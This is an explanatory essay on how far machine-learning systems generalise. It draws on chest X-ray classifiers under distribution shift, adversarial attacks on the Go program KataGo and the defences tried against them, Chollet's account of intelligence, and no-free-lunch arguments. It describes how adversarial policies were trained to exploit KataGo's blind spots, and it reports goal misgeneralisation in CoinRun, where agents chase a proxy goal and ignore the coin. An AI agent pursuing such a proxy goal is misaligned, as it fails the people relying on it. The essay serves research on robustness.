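# Specifying the scope of generalisation in machine learning systems

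## What is the scope of generalisation?

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples. For instance, a hospital's engineers can make software that spots fluid in the lungs without having to describe what fluid looks like on an X-ray. They collect X-rays that radiologists have already read, then run a procedure that adjusts a program until its answers mostly match the radiologists'. The program is useful when it is applied to X-rays that nobody has read. Generalisation is applying what a system has learned from its examples to other cases. The scope of generalisation is the set of cases over which a learned behaviour should hold, including cases that nobody has listed.

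Chest X-rays are a convenient example because several research groups have run much the same experiment on them. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Both were neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. The training images came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). For each of 14 findings, such as edema (fluid in the lungs) or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), a classifier produces a score and flags the finding when the score passes a threshold. The researchers then ran the classifiers, unchanged, on X-rays from Stanford Hospital in California and two hospitals in Hanoi. The NIH data don't determine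 whether Stanford and Hanoi belong to the scope, so somebody has to decide.

### The loss and the distribution

A training example pairs an input *x*, here an image, with a label *y*, here the correct findings. A model is a function *f* that turns any input into an output *f*(*x*). A loss is a rule that gives each output a number, with higher numbers for worse outputs. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) defines the simplest loss for classification as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training looks for a model with a low average loss over the training examples. This average is the objective, the quantity that training minimises. Other systems maximise an objective instead, such as a game score.

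What the designer cares about, though, is the loss on cases still to come, and to state that precisely one has to say where cases come from. The usual device is a probability distribution, which describes which images turn up, with which labels, and how often. The training distribution is the source of the training examples. The deployment distribution covers the cases the system meets in use, with their frequencies. For any distribution *Q*, the risk of a model is its expected loss on cases from *Q*:

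$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\,\mathrm{loss}(f(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

In words: draw a case from *Q*, run the model, note the loss, and average over endlessly many draws.

The subscript matters because the same model can have very different risks under different distributions. One of the models tested in *NeuroPlast* learned to detect pneumonia from children's X-rays taken in Guangzhou. It was right on 97.9% of images from the same cohort and 79.5% of images from a database compiled in Qatar and Bangladesh. Using the 0-or-1 loss in both cases, its estimated risk is about 0.021 under the first distribution and 0.205 under the second, nearly ten times higher.

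A designer writes down the loss and training produces *f*, but nobody writes down the distribution *Q*. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that learning would be trivial if anyone knew *Q*, because the best classifier for a yes-or-no label answers yes whenever the probability of yes, given the input, is at least one half. Since nobody knows *Q*, designers use collected data in its place and assume that the data resemble the cases to come. Some theorists replace the single *Q* with a set of candidate distributions, but the standard theory uses one and takes it to be the training distribution.

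### Why a random test split stays close to home

The assumption is called "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). It means that every example comes from the same unchanging source and that no draw influences another. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf think it is safe for handwritten digits collected from many different writers, but badly wrong for drug discovery, where chemists hand-pick the few compounds worth the cost of a laboratory test.

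To check a model, engineers divide their data at random, train on one part, and measure the average loss on the other, the test split. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain that anyone who uses the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it will tend to overestimate its performance. A strict experimenter can use a test split only once, and data set aside for testing can't be used for training. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the conditions under which a test score is a sound estimate of the risk. The test data must be independent of the model, drawn i.i.d. from one distribution, and sufficiently numerous.

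A test split that meets all those conditions estimates *R* only under the distribution the data came from, because shuffling gives the training and test sets the same distribution. If every image carries the same hospital's quirks, both sets will contain them, and a model that relies on them will pass the test. This is in-distribution performance, measured on test cases from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution cases come from a different source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. A model could tell them apart by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position in the frame, and an i.i.d. test cannot reveal which of these rules it has learned.

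The same thing happens with real patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH images and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai ones, so the hospital was a strong predictor of the diagnosis. Networks could identify the hospital from the image almost without error (99.95% of NIH images), partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner. The standard score is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on the pooled images scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled test images.

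To check whether Indiana's patients were simply harder to diagnose, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH. With a rate of 5% at each, the network scored 0.739 on its own test split and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score on the test split rose to 0.899, but performance in Indiana did not improve, with a score of 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the gap between the two scores in the unbalanced case is far too wide for that to explain.

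### Kinds of distribution shift

Any difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution is a distribution shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort the shifts that affect medical images into five kinds, each with a rough counterpart in general machine learning:

- Population shift (covariate shift) is a change in who or what appears in the inputs, such as older patients, while the right label for any given input stays the same.
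- Prevalence shift (label shift, or target shift) is a change in how common a condition is, while its appearance stays the same.
- Annotation shift (concept shift) is a change in how people label the same image, for instance because two hospitals follow different grading policies.
- Manifestation shift (conditional shift) is a change in how the same disease shows itself in the body.
- Acquisition shift (domain shift) is a change in how the same body turns into an image, through a new scanner, resolution or protocol.

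Names for these shifts vary across the field. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, illustrates covariate shift with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, which looks more like acquisition shift in the medical scheme.

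A change in prevalence alone can change a model's risk. On the outside images, the Guangzhou model detected 99.4% of pneumonia cases but correctly identified only 59.4% of healthy patients. Its overall accuracy was 79.5%, which implies that about half of those images showed pneumonia. In a clinic where one patient in a hundred has pneumonia, the same two rates would give an accuracy of only about 60%.

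The distribution can also shift without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 classifier scored an AUC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, whose collection period ran almost a year longer. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* used X-rays of US military veterans. Results changed little on an unseen dataset, except on a few labels, but varied sharply with the year of the study. Using a model can also shift the distribution. Grote and colleagues call this performativity and give the example of an epidemic forecast that informs a lockdown, which then changes the epidemic.

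In the Stanford and Hanoi experiment, how well the model generalised depended on the metric. The convolutional network, one of the two that Chapagai and colleagues trained, still ranked patients well. Its average AUC fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. On the findings that the NIH and Hanoi datasets share, it rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because the Vietnamese labels were cleaner. The decision thresholds transferred much less well. With the cut-off tuned on NIH data, the network flagged 42.4% of edema cases at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. A hospital that checked only the AUC would not have seen that the network missed almost all edema cases at that cut-off.

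Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, got a much worse result from what sounds like the same move. They trained seven networks on the NIH collection. The networks' average AUCs were between 0.869 and 0.921 on NIH images, but between 0.484 and 0.538 on Stanford images, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On images from a Spanish hospital, they scored between 0.723 and 0.895. The two teams used different networks, different lists of findings and different selections of Stanford images. Chapagai and colleagues graded their models against the consensus of several radiologists, while Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had extracted from written reports. Neither study shows which of these differences accounts for the gap, but the gap does mean that naming Stanford is not enough to specify a distribution. Someone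 who wants the system to work there still has to specify the patients, the images and whose reading counts as correct.

### Three things people call generalisation

In *No Free Dessert in Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar distinguishes three kinds of generalisation. A random test split measures generalisation from seen to unseen data, which holds when both come from the same source. A buyer usually needs generalisation from training to application, but application data are rarely just like training data. Generalisation from sample to population means drawing a wider claim from a result, such as that a program diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists do.

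Each claim needs different support. The first mainly requires splitting the data properly. The second requires an account of how the training data came about and whom they left out, assumptions about the cases the model will be used on, tests on outside data, and monitoring after release. The claim about radiologists requires checking that the test images resemble those a radiologist sees in a year in their difficulty, quality and share of healthy patients. Molnar adds that researchers often don't state how far a claim should generalise, and that other people will overextend it even if the researchers don't.

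In the running example, the NIH test split supports only the first. The Stanford and Hanoi results bear on the second, for those hospitals and image collections. The claim that "neural networks can read chest X-rays" belongs to the third, and three sites are weak evidence for it.

### Where a system should work, and how far a lesson should spread

So far, scope has meant the hospitals, patients, machines and years for which a system should work. One can try to specify these with a description or a list. Freiesleben and Zezulka take up a distinction between a task as people describe it, such as "language translation", and the task as a particular dataset instantiates it, such as English texts paired with German ones. "Reading chest X-rays" is a short description, but it leaves open whether newborns count. A dataset of X-rays settles which cases are included, but omits nearly all the others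 that the system should handle.

Scope can also concern a single lesson rather than a whole system. This is clearest in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2021) first trained a network on a dataset of 224,316 adult X-rays and then fine-tuned it on a dataset of 4,172 children's X-rays. The method helps only if some of what the network learned from adults carries over, such as what an inflamed patch of lung looks like. Other lessons, perhaps about the normal size of a heart, should not be applied to children.

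Suppose a hospital discovers that its classifier treats the metal token in the corner of an image as a sign of pneumonia, and fine-tunes it on a few hundred images with the token painted out. The classifier might learn to ignore only this token and still rely on the printed lettering beside it. It might learn to ignore every marking that is not part of the patient, which is what the hospital wants. Or it might also learn to ignore pacemakers and chest drains, which a doctor may want it to notice. All three outcomes could fit the few hundred images equally well. Even a complete list of the places and scanners where the classifier will be used would not determine which outcome occurs.

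### Interpretable models, explanations and mechanisms

How far a model generalises what it has learned depends on which features of its input it responds to, and researchers have several methods for trying to identify those features. Whether an unsettled scope of generalisation is a reason to want any of these methods is a separate question.

An interpretable model is designed so that a person can read how it reaches its outputs. Examples include a short list of if-then rules and an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each input variable. The network that Zech and colleagues used had 6,963,081 parameters, and nobody can read it that way.

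A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. For example, Chapagai and colleagues studied saliency maps, which are heat maps over an X-ray that mark the regions with the most influence on a score.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internal computations. Researchers try to work out what parts of the network respond to and how those parts combine to produce an output, somewhat as an engineer might reverse-engineer a program without its source code.

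## Why can a goal be stated exactly when the cases cannot?

A hospital that buys an X-ray classifier can state its objective in one line, "make as few errors as possible", or in symbols, "minimise $R_Q(f)$". The formula is short because *Q*, the source of the cases, appears only as a letter. Describing the patients, scanners and years it stands for would take pages and still leave cases out. A goal can be stated exactly because it can be a rule for judging cases, which people can apply even to cases they didn't foresee, whereas the scope consists of the cases themselves.

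Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, find a similar gap in everyday talk about robustness. People call a coffee machine robust when it is generally reliable, but nobody can test that claim without knowing which changes in conditions the machine should withstand and how much worse the coffee may get. An exact standard for good coffee would not specify either.

Games have the most exact goals, so if an exact goal also determined its scope, we would expect to see this in games.

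### An exact goal in the game of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point beside it. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version written for computers, the game ends when both players pass. Each player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points in areas that touch only their stones. A few lines of code can score any possible finished game, whether or not anyone ever plays it.

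KataGo is the strongest Go program whose code and networks are public. Its creator, David Wu, describes how it learns in Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and produces plausible moves and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then tries out moves and runs the network on the resulting positions to find a better move than the network's first guess. The program plays huge numbers of games against itself this way. Training adjusts the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves that the search chose, which makes the next round of search stronger.

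The rules of Go decide the winner of every game KataGo trains on, but the network's parameters change only in response to positions that came up in those games. In any other position, KataGo's evaluation is whatever those parameters happen to produce. These evaluations are usually excellent, since KataGo plays far better than any human in games that were not in its training.

### The attack on KataGo

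Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for positions that KataGo, a Go program, handles badly. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary could place stones or pass, like any player. During training it could also feed positions to KataGo's network and see the outputs, but not the parameters. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving up to the strongest, and learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

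The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A repeat of the attack against the patched program exposed a deeper weakness. The adversary lured KataGo into building a large group of stones that closed into a loop, then surrounded the loop and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which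 take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The adversary is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it, but its trick is simple enough to teach. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer.

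Wu says that people are not entirely sure why the network misjudges groups that form loops, but gives a partial explanation. A group is normally safe if it encloses two "eyes", empty points that the opponent cannot fill. A rule of thumb distinguishes real eyes from false ones by counting how many of the four diagonal neighbours the opponent holds. It works for ordinary groups but fails for a group that loops back on itself. Such groups are rare in self-play, so the network applies to them a pattern that is right almost everywhere else.

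### Attempts at defence

Adding looped groups to KataGo's training games did not cure its weakness, which suggests that a shortage of such examples was not the only problem. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions with loops, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved networks.

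In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and added two of their own. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the new KataGo. The second was a different type of network. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, meaning that each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, but a loop can span much of the board. The team therefore trained a Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly, and brought it to professional level.

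Every defended program lost to a newly trained attacker:

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, with loop positions | Variant of the original loop | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | "Gift" attack, no loop | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions added | Larger, oblong loop | 65,536 | 56% |
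| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Elongated loop | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Loop around small groups, crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The elongated loop won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and most attacks took more compute to find. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all eight of the earlier adversaries. But what it had learned from them didn't carry over well to the next kind of loop, although humans find the differences subtle and the defence no harder.

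Network design may matter more than the vision transformer result suggests. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers. They played their networks against the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained a loop. The adversary succeeded in 70.44% of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. But both networks had learned from human games rather than self-play, and the adversary was not retrained against either of them. Every earlier defence did poorly once someone retrained the attacker, so the lower figure is weak evidence that the mixed design fixes the problem.

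Wu said in the 2026 interview that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the looped positions it once got wrong correctly, but that the underlying problem is unsolved. KataGo released its first official transformer models in July 2026 and had switched its self-play to them by mid-September, so all the win rates above are for older networks.

### Four reasons why the cases resist listing

Several different difficulties are tangled together here, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

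The plainest reason is the number of cases. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. Volunteers for KataGo's current training run have uploaded 5,377,740,448 rows of data from about 106 million games. Even if each row held a different position, that would cover about one position in $2 \times 10^{162}$. This hardly matters for ordinary fights, because the network generalises well from one to another, but it does matter for loops. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the defence experiments, a KataGo developer lists about ten of the ways in which looped positions differ, including the length of the loop, the size of its eye, whether the group inside is alive, how many empty points each group has left, and whether there is a second loop inside the first. If each of these had only two possible values and the values combined freely, there would be about a thousand kinds of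 loop, without counting where on the board they were.

A case can also be missing from a list because nobody has thought of it. People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analyst since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the loops before they did. By late 2023 the developers knew about loops and were training on them. Tseng and colleagues then found the "gift" attack, in which KataGo pointlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. It plays as if it could take one back, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocks the recapture. According to the developer's comment, the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the network's predictions in the gift positions did not change when the rule did. More memory would not have added this case to a list, because a person or program had to find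 it first.

A third difficulty is that most words people use to mark out a scope do not settle every possible case. Go avoids this because every point on the board is black, white or empty. In *Verifiability* (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined that the cat next door grew to a gigantic size, or died and came back to life. The rules for using the word "cat" do not determine whether it would still be one. Waismann called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. One can sharpen a vague word such as "heap" by fixing a number of grains, but no set of rules for "cat" or "gold" anticipates everything that might turn up.

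The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart observed that the rule plainly covers a car and asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Lon Fuller replied the same year with the example of a working army truck that veterans want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule is meant to keep it out. Hart's later book, *The Concept of Law* (1961), attributes such puzzles to two human limits. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their aim is unsettled until a case forces a choice, for instance between quiet in the park and a child's pleasure in an electric toy car.

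A court can leave the status of roller skates undecided until someone is fined for wearing them. But unless its designer has built in a way to abstain, a camera system trained to enforce the same rule already classifies roller skates, the toy car and the memorial as allowed or forbidden, even if nobody has considered them.

Finally, the world changes, sometimes because of the system itself. Once the loop attack was public, people used it against KataGo and other leading programs, and online players found new arrangements of loops, some of which went into KataGo's training. The games that strong programs had to play changed even though the rules of Go stayed the same. Freiesleben and Grote give a similar example of a model that estimates the risk that loan applicants will default. The model might treat different social groups fairly when it is released, but if better-off applicants then learned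 what it rewarded and adjusted their applications, the others would end up with higher interest rates. A list of cases that was complete at release would then be out of date because the model had been used.

These difficulties require different kinds of work. More data or a better network helps with the number of cases, deliberate search finds unknown cases, and monitoring detects change. Open texture requires a decision about what people want, which more data cannot settle.

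### Chollet's account of intelligence and scope

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet makes scope part of the definition of intelligence. The paper starts from a complaint about tests of skill. A developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task by writing in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, so a high score on that task reveals little about how the system would cope with something else. Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system turns what it has into new skill, over a stated scope of tasks. Without the averaging over different courses of training, the formula looks roughly like this:

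$$\text{intelligence over } S \;\approx\; \operatorname*{average}_{T \in S}\; w_T\,\frac{D_T}{P_T + E_T}$$

*S* is the scope and *T* is a task in it. The weight $w_T$ expresses how much that task matters. $D_T$ is the generalisation difficulty, or how far a good solution goes beyond what the system encountered in training. $P_T$ is the relevant knowledge the system had from the start, and $E_T$ is the relevant information it gained from experience. A system scores well if it solves tasks with high generalisation difficulty using little prior knowledge and experience.

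On this account, nobody can say how intelligent a system is without naming the scope *S*, and two people who choose different scopes may rank the same two systems differently. Chollet holds that human intelligence is also general only relative to a scope, the range of tasks humans face, and he recommends that range as the reference for machines.

Chollet also distinguishes two kinds of generalisation by who has not met a situation before. In system-centric generalisation, a system handles situations that are new to it, as when a classifier reads a held-out X-ray. In developer-aware generalisation, a system handles situations that neither it nor its developer has met. The distinction matters because developers can build their own foresight into a system. When KataGo's developers added looped positions to its training, KataGo got better at loops, but people had discovered that loops needed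 attention. The gift attack was new to both KataGo and its developers, and KataGo failed on it.

Local generalisation means coping with new instances of a known task. The developer can foresee how these instances will vary, and so can try to write the scope as a list. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developer could not have foreseen. One of Chollet's examples is a robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. No list of such situations can be complete, because the developer can only list what they have foreseen. Testing broad generalisation therefore requires tasks from someone else, which is why Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, keeps some of its puzzles private.

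The definition does not specify the scope *S* or the weight $w_T$ of each task within it, though, so somebody still has to choose them.

### Are goals really exact?

A critic could reply that goals only look exact. The hospital wants its patients to get better, and the share of wrong calls is a measurable proxy for that. The 0-or-1 loss counts a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad, which few doctors would. Even in Go, the written rule and the players' intention can differ. KataGo lost to the passing trick because the adversary had left some stones inside KataGo's territory, and under Tromp-Taylor rules those stones cancelled the points. Human players would normally have agreed that the stones were dead, removed them and given KataGo the game. Tromp-Taylor scoring is exact partly because it doesn't depend on that agreement.

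An exact goal may well be the wrong one. The asymmetry between goals and cases remains, because it requires only that someone can write down an exact goal, good or bad, that can be used to judge cases nobody foresaw. A dataset is an exact stand-in for scope, but it provides no way to judge the cases it leaves out.

The critic's examples are both proxies that work over some range of cases, and designers rarely write that range down. Tromp-Taylor scoring agrees with human scoring as long as the players capture all the dead stones before they pass. The share of wrong calls is a reasonable proxy for patients' welfare where the two kinds of error do similar harm. Much of the inexactness in goals outside games is therefore due to unstated scope. Some of it has a different source, as in Hart's park example, where lawmakers who have not decided how much they value quiet have an unfinished goal, however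 well they know their park.

### Does an exact goal already fix the scope?

The opposite objection is that scope needs no separate treatment because goals can be exact. If the goal determines what counts as correct for every possible input, then the scope is every possible input, which can be stated in one line.

Go is a finite game with no hidden information, so its rules imply a best achievable result from every legal position, including positions from which play can loop. "All legal positions" describes a scope exactly, even though nobody can list all the positions or check a program on every one.

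But no program can meet such a demand. According to Wu, the largest board for which anyone has proved optimal play is 5 by 5, or possibly 5 by 6. Any real player on the full board will be imperfect, and the rules don't determine where its mistakes should fall. They don't determine which player is best either. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so the best of the three depends on whom they will meet, which is a fact about *Q*.

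Tseng and colleagues faced this problem when defining robustness for a Go program, and they used three definitions. Under the first, a program is robust if nobody can make it commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid. Under the second, it is robust if training a successful attacker takes a great deal of computing, and under the third, if it can overcome its weaknesses when given more computing time per move. A program could do well by one definition and poorly by another, and the rules of Go don't determine which matters most. KataGo's developers and Tseng's team were both training a program to win at Go, but they chose different training games. The developers started well under 1% of the program's games from special positions, to protect its strength in normal play. Tseng's team had its program play 18% of its games against an adversary, and accepted that it might play ordinary Go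 somewhat worse.

The objection is harder to make outside games. "Minimise classification error" applies to an image only if the image has a correct label. Somebody has to decide the label for roller skates in the park before there is any error to minimise.

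## Why does training data not settle what happens on new cases?

Even if someone has decided the right label for every possible case, a learning system is trained on only some of those labels. Many rules fit the training labels but give different labels to the remaining cases. In a small enough problem, one can count these rules.

### Sixteen ways to fill four blanks

A clinic records four yes/no facts about each patient: fever, cough, chest pain and low oxygen. These can combine in $2^4 = 16$ ways, and for each combination the right answer to "does this patient need an X-ray?" is yes or no. A doctor has answered for 12 of the combinations, and a learner has to predict the answers for the other four.

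Each blank can hold a yes or a no, so there are again $2^4 = 16$ ways to fill all four. Each way gives a complete rule that fits all the doctor's answers. For any single blank, eight of these rules have a yes and eight have a no.

Whatever four guesses a learner makes, one of the 16 rules agrees with all four, four rules agree with three, six with two, four with one, and one with none. Averaged over the 16 rules, the learner gets two guesses right. A learner that always guesses the opposite also averages two, as does someone tossing a coin.

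In general, if there are *n* possible inputs, *k* possible labels and *m* inputs already labelled, then $k^{\,n-m}$ rules fit the data, and an equal share of them assigns each possible label to an unseen input (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*). A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 dots can take $2^{100}$ forms, so a million labelled pictures would leave more than $10^{30}$ unlabelled.

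### No free lunch, and grue

The clinic example illustrates the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. If so, cross-validation, which picks the model that does best on held-out data, is no more justified than picking the model that does worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, accept the count but not the conclusion. Giving all 16 rules equal weight amounts to assuming that the doctor's 12 answers carry no information about the other four. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so all learners do equally badly there. They think Wolpert needed to justify the equal weights and did not. A weaker result still holds without equal weights. Every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where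 another learner does well.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a related problem in the 1950s with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2036, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the second implies that any emerald not examined before that date is blue.

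Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". His own solution was that people extend words that have a record of successful use. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that even someone sure that past patterns continue would need to know which pattern to extend.

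Classifiers can follow grue-like rules too. One rule might label every chest X-ray correctly, while another labels NIH X-rays correctly and gives all others the wrong label. Both rules give the same answers on NIH X-rays, so no number of those images can distinguish them.

### What inductive bias adds

An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer some rules that fit its data over others. Suppose the doctor's 12 answers all follow the rule "X-ray if oxygen is low". A learner that prefers rules using a single fact will fill the four blanks by the same rule. If there is an even chance that this rule is the true one, and otherwise all 16 ways of filling the blanks are equally likely, the learner can expect to get three of the four right, while a learner with the opposite preference can expect to get one.

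The bias helped because it suited the clinic. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains more generally that, for any symmetric loss, how well an algorithm generalises depends on how well its guesses align with the actual probabilities of the possible rules.

Simplicity is hard to define, so a preference for simple rules may not settle what happens on new cases. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it always returns its input, and so returns 0 for 0. But in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, as a clock does at 12, the formula $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ fits the same three points and returns 9 for 0. One recommendation from learning theory is to choose from a small family of functions, but that doesn't decide between these two, because each belongs to a family of 361.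 People find the first family more natural, but nothing in the data favours it.

Past experience can't justify a bias from scratch either, because the same counting argument applies to whole problems. However many problems a learner has solved, the solution to the next one could logically be anything. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a population of creatures that each compute a fixed function and die if they get an answer wrong. If the first generation contains every possible function equally often, the survivors do no better than chance on the next question.

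Their own proposal is a bias towards short programs, where "short" is relative to the information already at hand. They consider this the only known answer to the regress, though no computer can carry it out exactly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald have a more modest aim. They treat many standard algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a model chosen for the problem. Theory can then show that an algorithm uses the model well, but justifying the choice of model requires knowledge of the problem.

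### Equal scores, different models

Nobody writes down the whole bias of a neural network. It comes partly from the network's design and partly from details of the training procedure that engineers choose for convenience. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed how much such details can matter in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting values of the parameters.

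On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs was almost useless for predicting which copies would do best on the pixelated versions. The researchers called this underspecification, meaning that many models do equally well on the available test but behave differently elsewhere.

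A larger network, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, did better, averaging 55.5% on the pixelated photographs. Its standard deviation there was 0.8 points, still several times the figure for ordinary photographs. Both networks are old, so their accuracy doesn't show what current models can do. The experiment's logic still applies, because when many models do equally well on a test, the choice among them has to depend on something other than that test.

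In the pixelation experiment, copies that coped well with pixelation did no better or worse than the others on ordinary photographs. Further tests or constraints could therefore pick out a better model without lowering the ordinary score. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks had a different problem, because using the hospital as a clue improved their results on the test split.

Underspecification can occur without a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues also studied a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person infects others, and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and *D* is 10, and also if β is 0.4 and *D* is 5. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population would be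 infected at the peak in the first case and about 15% in the second.

### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment, and training adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. The training data may not determine which goal the agent will pursue in a new situation. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

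The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

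The agent's skills had carried over, but it behaved as if its goal were to move right. The reward was correct, since the coin was worth 10 points wherever it was. But "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every training level, so a million more levels of that kind would not have distinguished between the two goals.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment. This time the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level during training, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. A maze task, in which a mouse had to reach some cheese, needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within the upper right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that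 region was quite large.

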